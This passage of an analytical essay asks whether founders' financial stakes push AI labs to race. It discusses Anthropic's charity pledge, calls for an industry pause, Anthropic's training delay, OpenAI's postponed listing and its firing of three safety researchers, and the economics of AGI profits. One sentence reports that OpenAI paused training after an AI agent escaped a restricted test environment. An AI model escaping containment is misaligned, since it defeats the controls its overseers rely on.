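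According to Anthropic's prospectus, the pledge is voluntary and revocable. But the founders' interest in charity seems to predate their wealth. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, recalls that when he and Amodei were doctoral students, they talked about which causes do the most good.

The pledge changes the founders' incentives less than its size suggests. If the founder in the launch example gave away 80% of a $10 billion holding and cared only about the rest, launching would bring them $1 billion, which they would keep whatever happened next. A catastrophe would cost them their remaining $2 billion of shares. They would still accept up to a 50% risk of a catastrophe they would survive, because at that risk the average loss would equal the certain gain. If the catastrophe would kill them, the highest risk they would accept would fall from 1% to about 0.2%. A founder who cared as much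 about the donated money as about their own would accept the same risks as without the pledge.

The pledge also gives charities a financial interest in Anthropic's success. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the value of the company's giving depends on its share price. Charities that expect the money will therefore receive less if caution lowers that price.

### The calls for a slower pace

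In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause, but only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, according to Parekh, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

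Calls like these are weak evidence because a company gives up little by making them. The blogger Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, called it convenient for Anthropic if competitors paused while its own revenue kept coming in. A shared limit could protect the leading company's position or give a weaker one time to catch up, so both might support it for selfish reasons. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American he didn't think Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down. But someone who sincerely feared the race would ask for the same thing. Huang's dissent fits the argument about stakes a little better, since Nvidia could sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down.

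### Delayed models

Anthropic also acted on its own. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse.

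*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial in a race" this close. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, the delay would use up about half its lead.

Anthropic has also made a smaller promise to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models led to disaster, the 14-day waits would postpone it by 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do.

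The delay apparently didn't cost Anthropic's owners anything at first. The shares rose about 8% that morning, to $98.85, which made each founder about $1.8 billion richer on paper. The rise makes it harder to call the delay a financial sacrifice, but it also contradicts the idea that investors always punish caution. Investors may have thought a six-week delay unimportant, especially since Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company's existing models stayed on sale. They may also have welcomed better security. The shares had fallen below the IPO price of $83 the week before, so part of the rise could have been a recovery from that drop.

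OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment. A company would also stop after such an incident to protect its business. The pause shows that OpenAI will sometimes stop when something goes visibly wrong, but not that it would stop for a danger that hadn't yet appeared.

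### Two listings and three dismissals

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work needed on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He later said OpenAI would put its mission first even if its shares one day fell a lot.

Postponing its listing makes it harder for OpenAI's staff and investors to sell their shares, so it may be a real sacrifice. But it doesn't delay any model, and OpenAI can still raise money privately. Companies also postpone listings for ordinary business reasons, and outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced this decision.

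Anthropic's listing in November was in its financial interest, but it doesn't prove that the company put money before safety, because the proceeds could also pay for safety work. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters that day, calling for a ban on AI that improves itself. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic over safety, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Resignations like his show that a stake in the company doesn't keep everyone there, but they don't show why others stay.

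OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is even harder to interpret. On 9 October it announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside evaluator, was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. OpenAI denies that it fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

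If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping an outsider check its work, and others may now be afraid to do the same. OpenAI's account is that it enforced a confidentiality rule, and many employers have such rules. Even if the researchers are right, that would not prove that profit was the motive, because a government laboratory might also punish staff for sharing sensitive information.

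### If AGI never makes its builders rich

The stake may be worth much less than its holders expect. If AI systems learn to improve themselves, all the leading companies could end up with nearly the same software, because they use similar chips and data. Customers would then choose the cheapest, and competition would push profits towards zero, as it does for farmers who sell identical wheat. Even if AGI transformed the economy, most of the gains could go to customers or to the owners of land and electricity.

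This could turn out to be wrong if one company got so far ahead that it had no real competitors, or if it had data that nobody else could obtain. It could also be wrong if a company kept its best AI for its own use and made money from what the AI invented.

Even if the prediction is right, builders respond to the profits they expect, and they don't need to wait for AGI to get paid. An Anthropic employee can sell shares to someone who still expects the profits, although many can't sell most of theirs until next spring. Expected profits are therefore enough for the argument to hold, as long as buyers expect them too.

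Short-lived profits could also make the race more dangerous. Suppose the first company to build AGI would earn $50 billion a month. If its advantage lasted forever, the profits would be worth $20 trillion today at an interest rate of 3% a year, and starting a month late would cost 0.25% of that. If rivals were sure to catch up six months from now, the profits would be worth only about $300 billion, and starting a month late would cost a sixth of them. To save that month, an owner who cared only about money would accept a one-in-six chance of losing everything, compared with one in 400 if the advantage lasted forever.

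If rivals would catch up at once, there would be nothing to win by arriving first, and this reason to hurry would disappear.

### Largest, or easiest to change?

Nobody has measured whether the stake is the largest cause, and there may be no single answer, because the causes strengthen one another. Fear of China makes governments less willing to restrain companies, and investors' money gives those companies the means to race. Because causes interact in this way, Gan's model gave no single figure for how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize.

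Even if the stake isn't the core risk, it is probably easier to change than the other causes of the race. Governments can't stop scientists from wanting fame, and ending the rivalry with China would require China's agreement. But a company or a legislature can rewrite the legal terms of ownership. OpenAI has done so twice, though the second time it removed a limit on profits because investors wanted it gone. Anthropic's employees have so much of their wealth in its shares that they would probably resist a similar limit.

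It may be easier to regulate what companies do than what they own. Amodei's proposed law would let government or licensed testers block a model's training as well as its release. This would restrain developers whether they rushed for money, fame or their country, and nobody would have to determine the motive. But the companies' owners would still have a financial reason to lobby for a weaker version.
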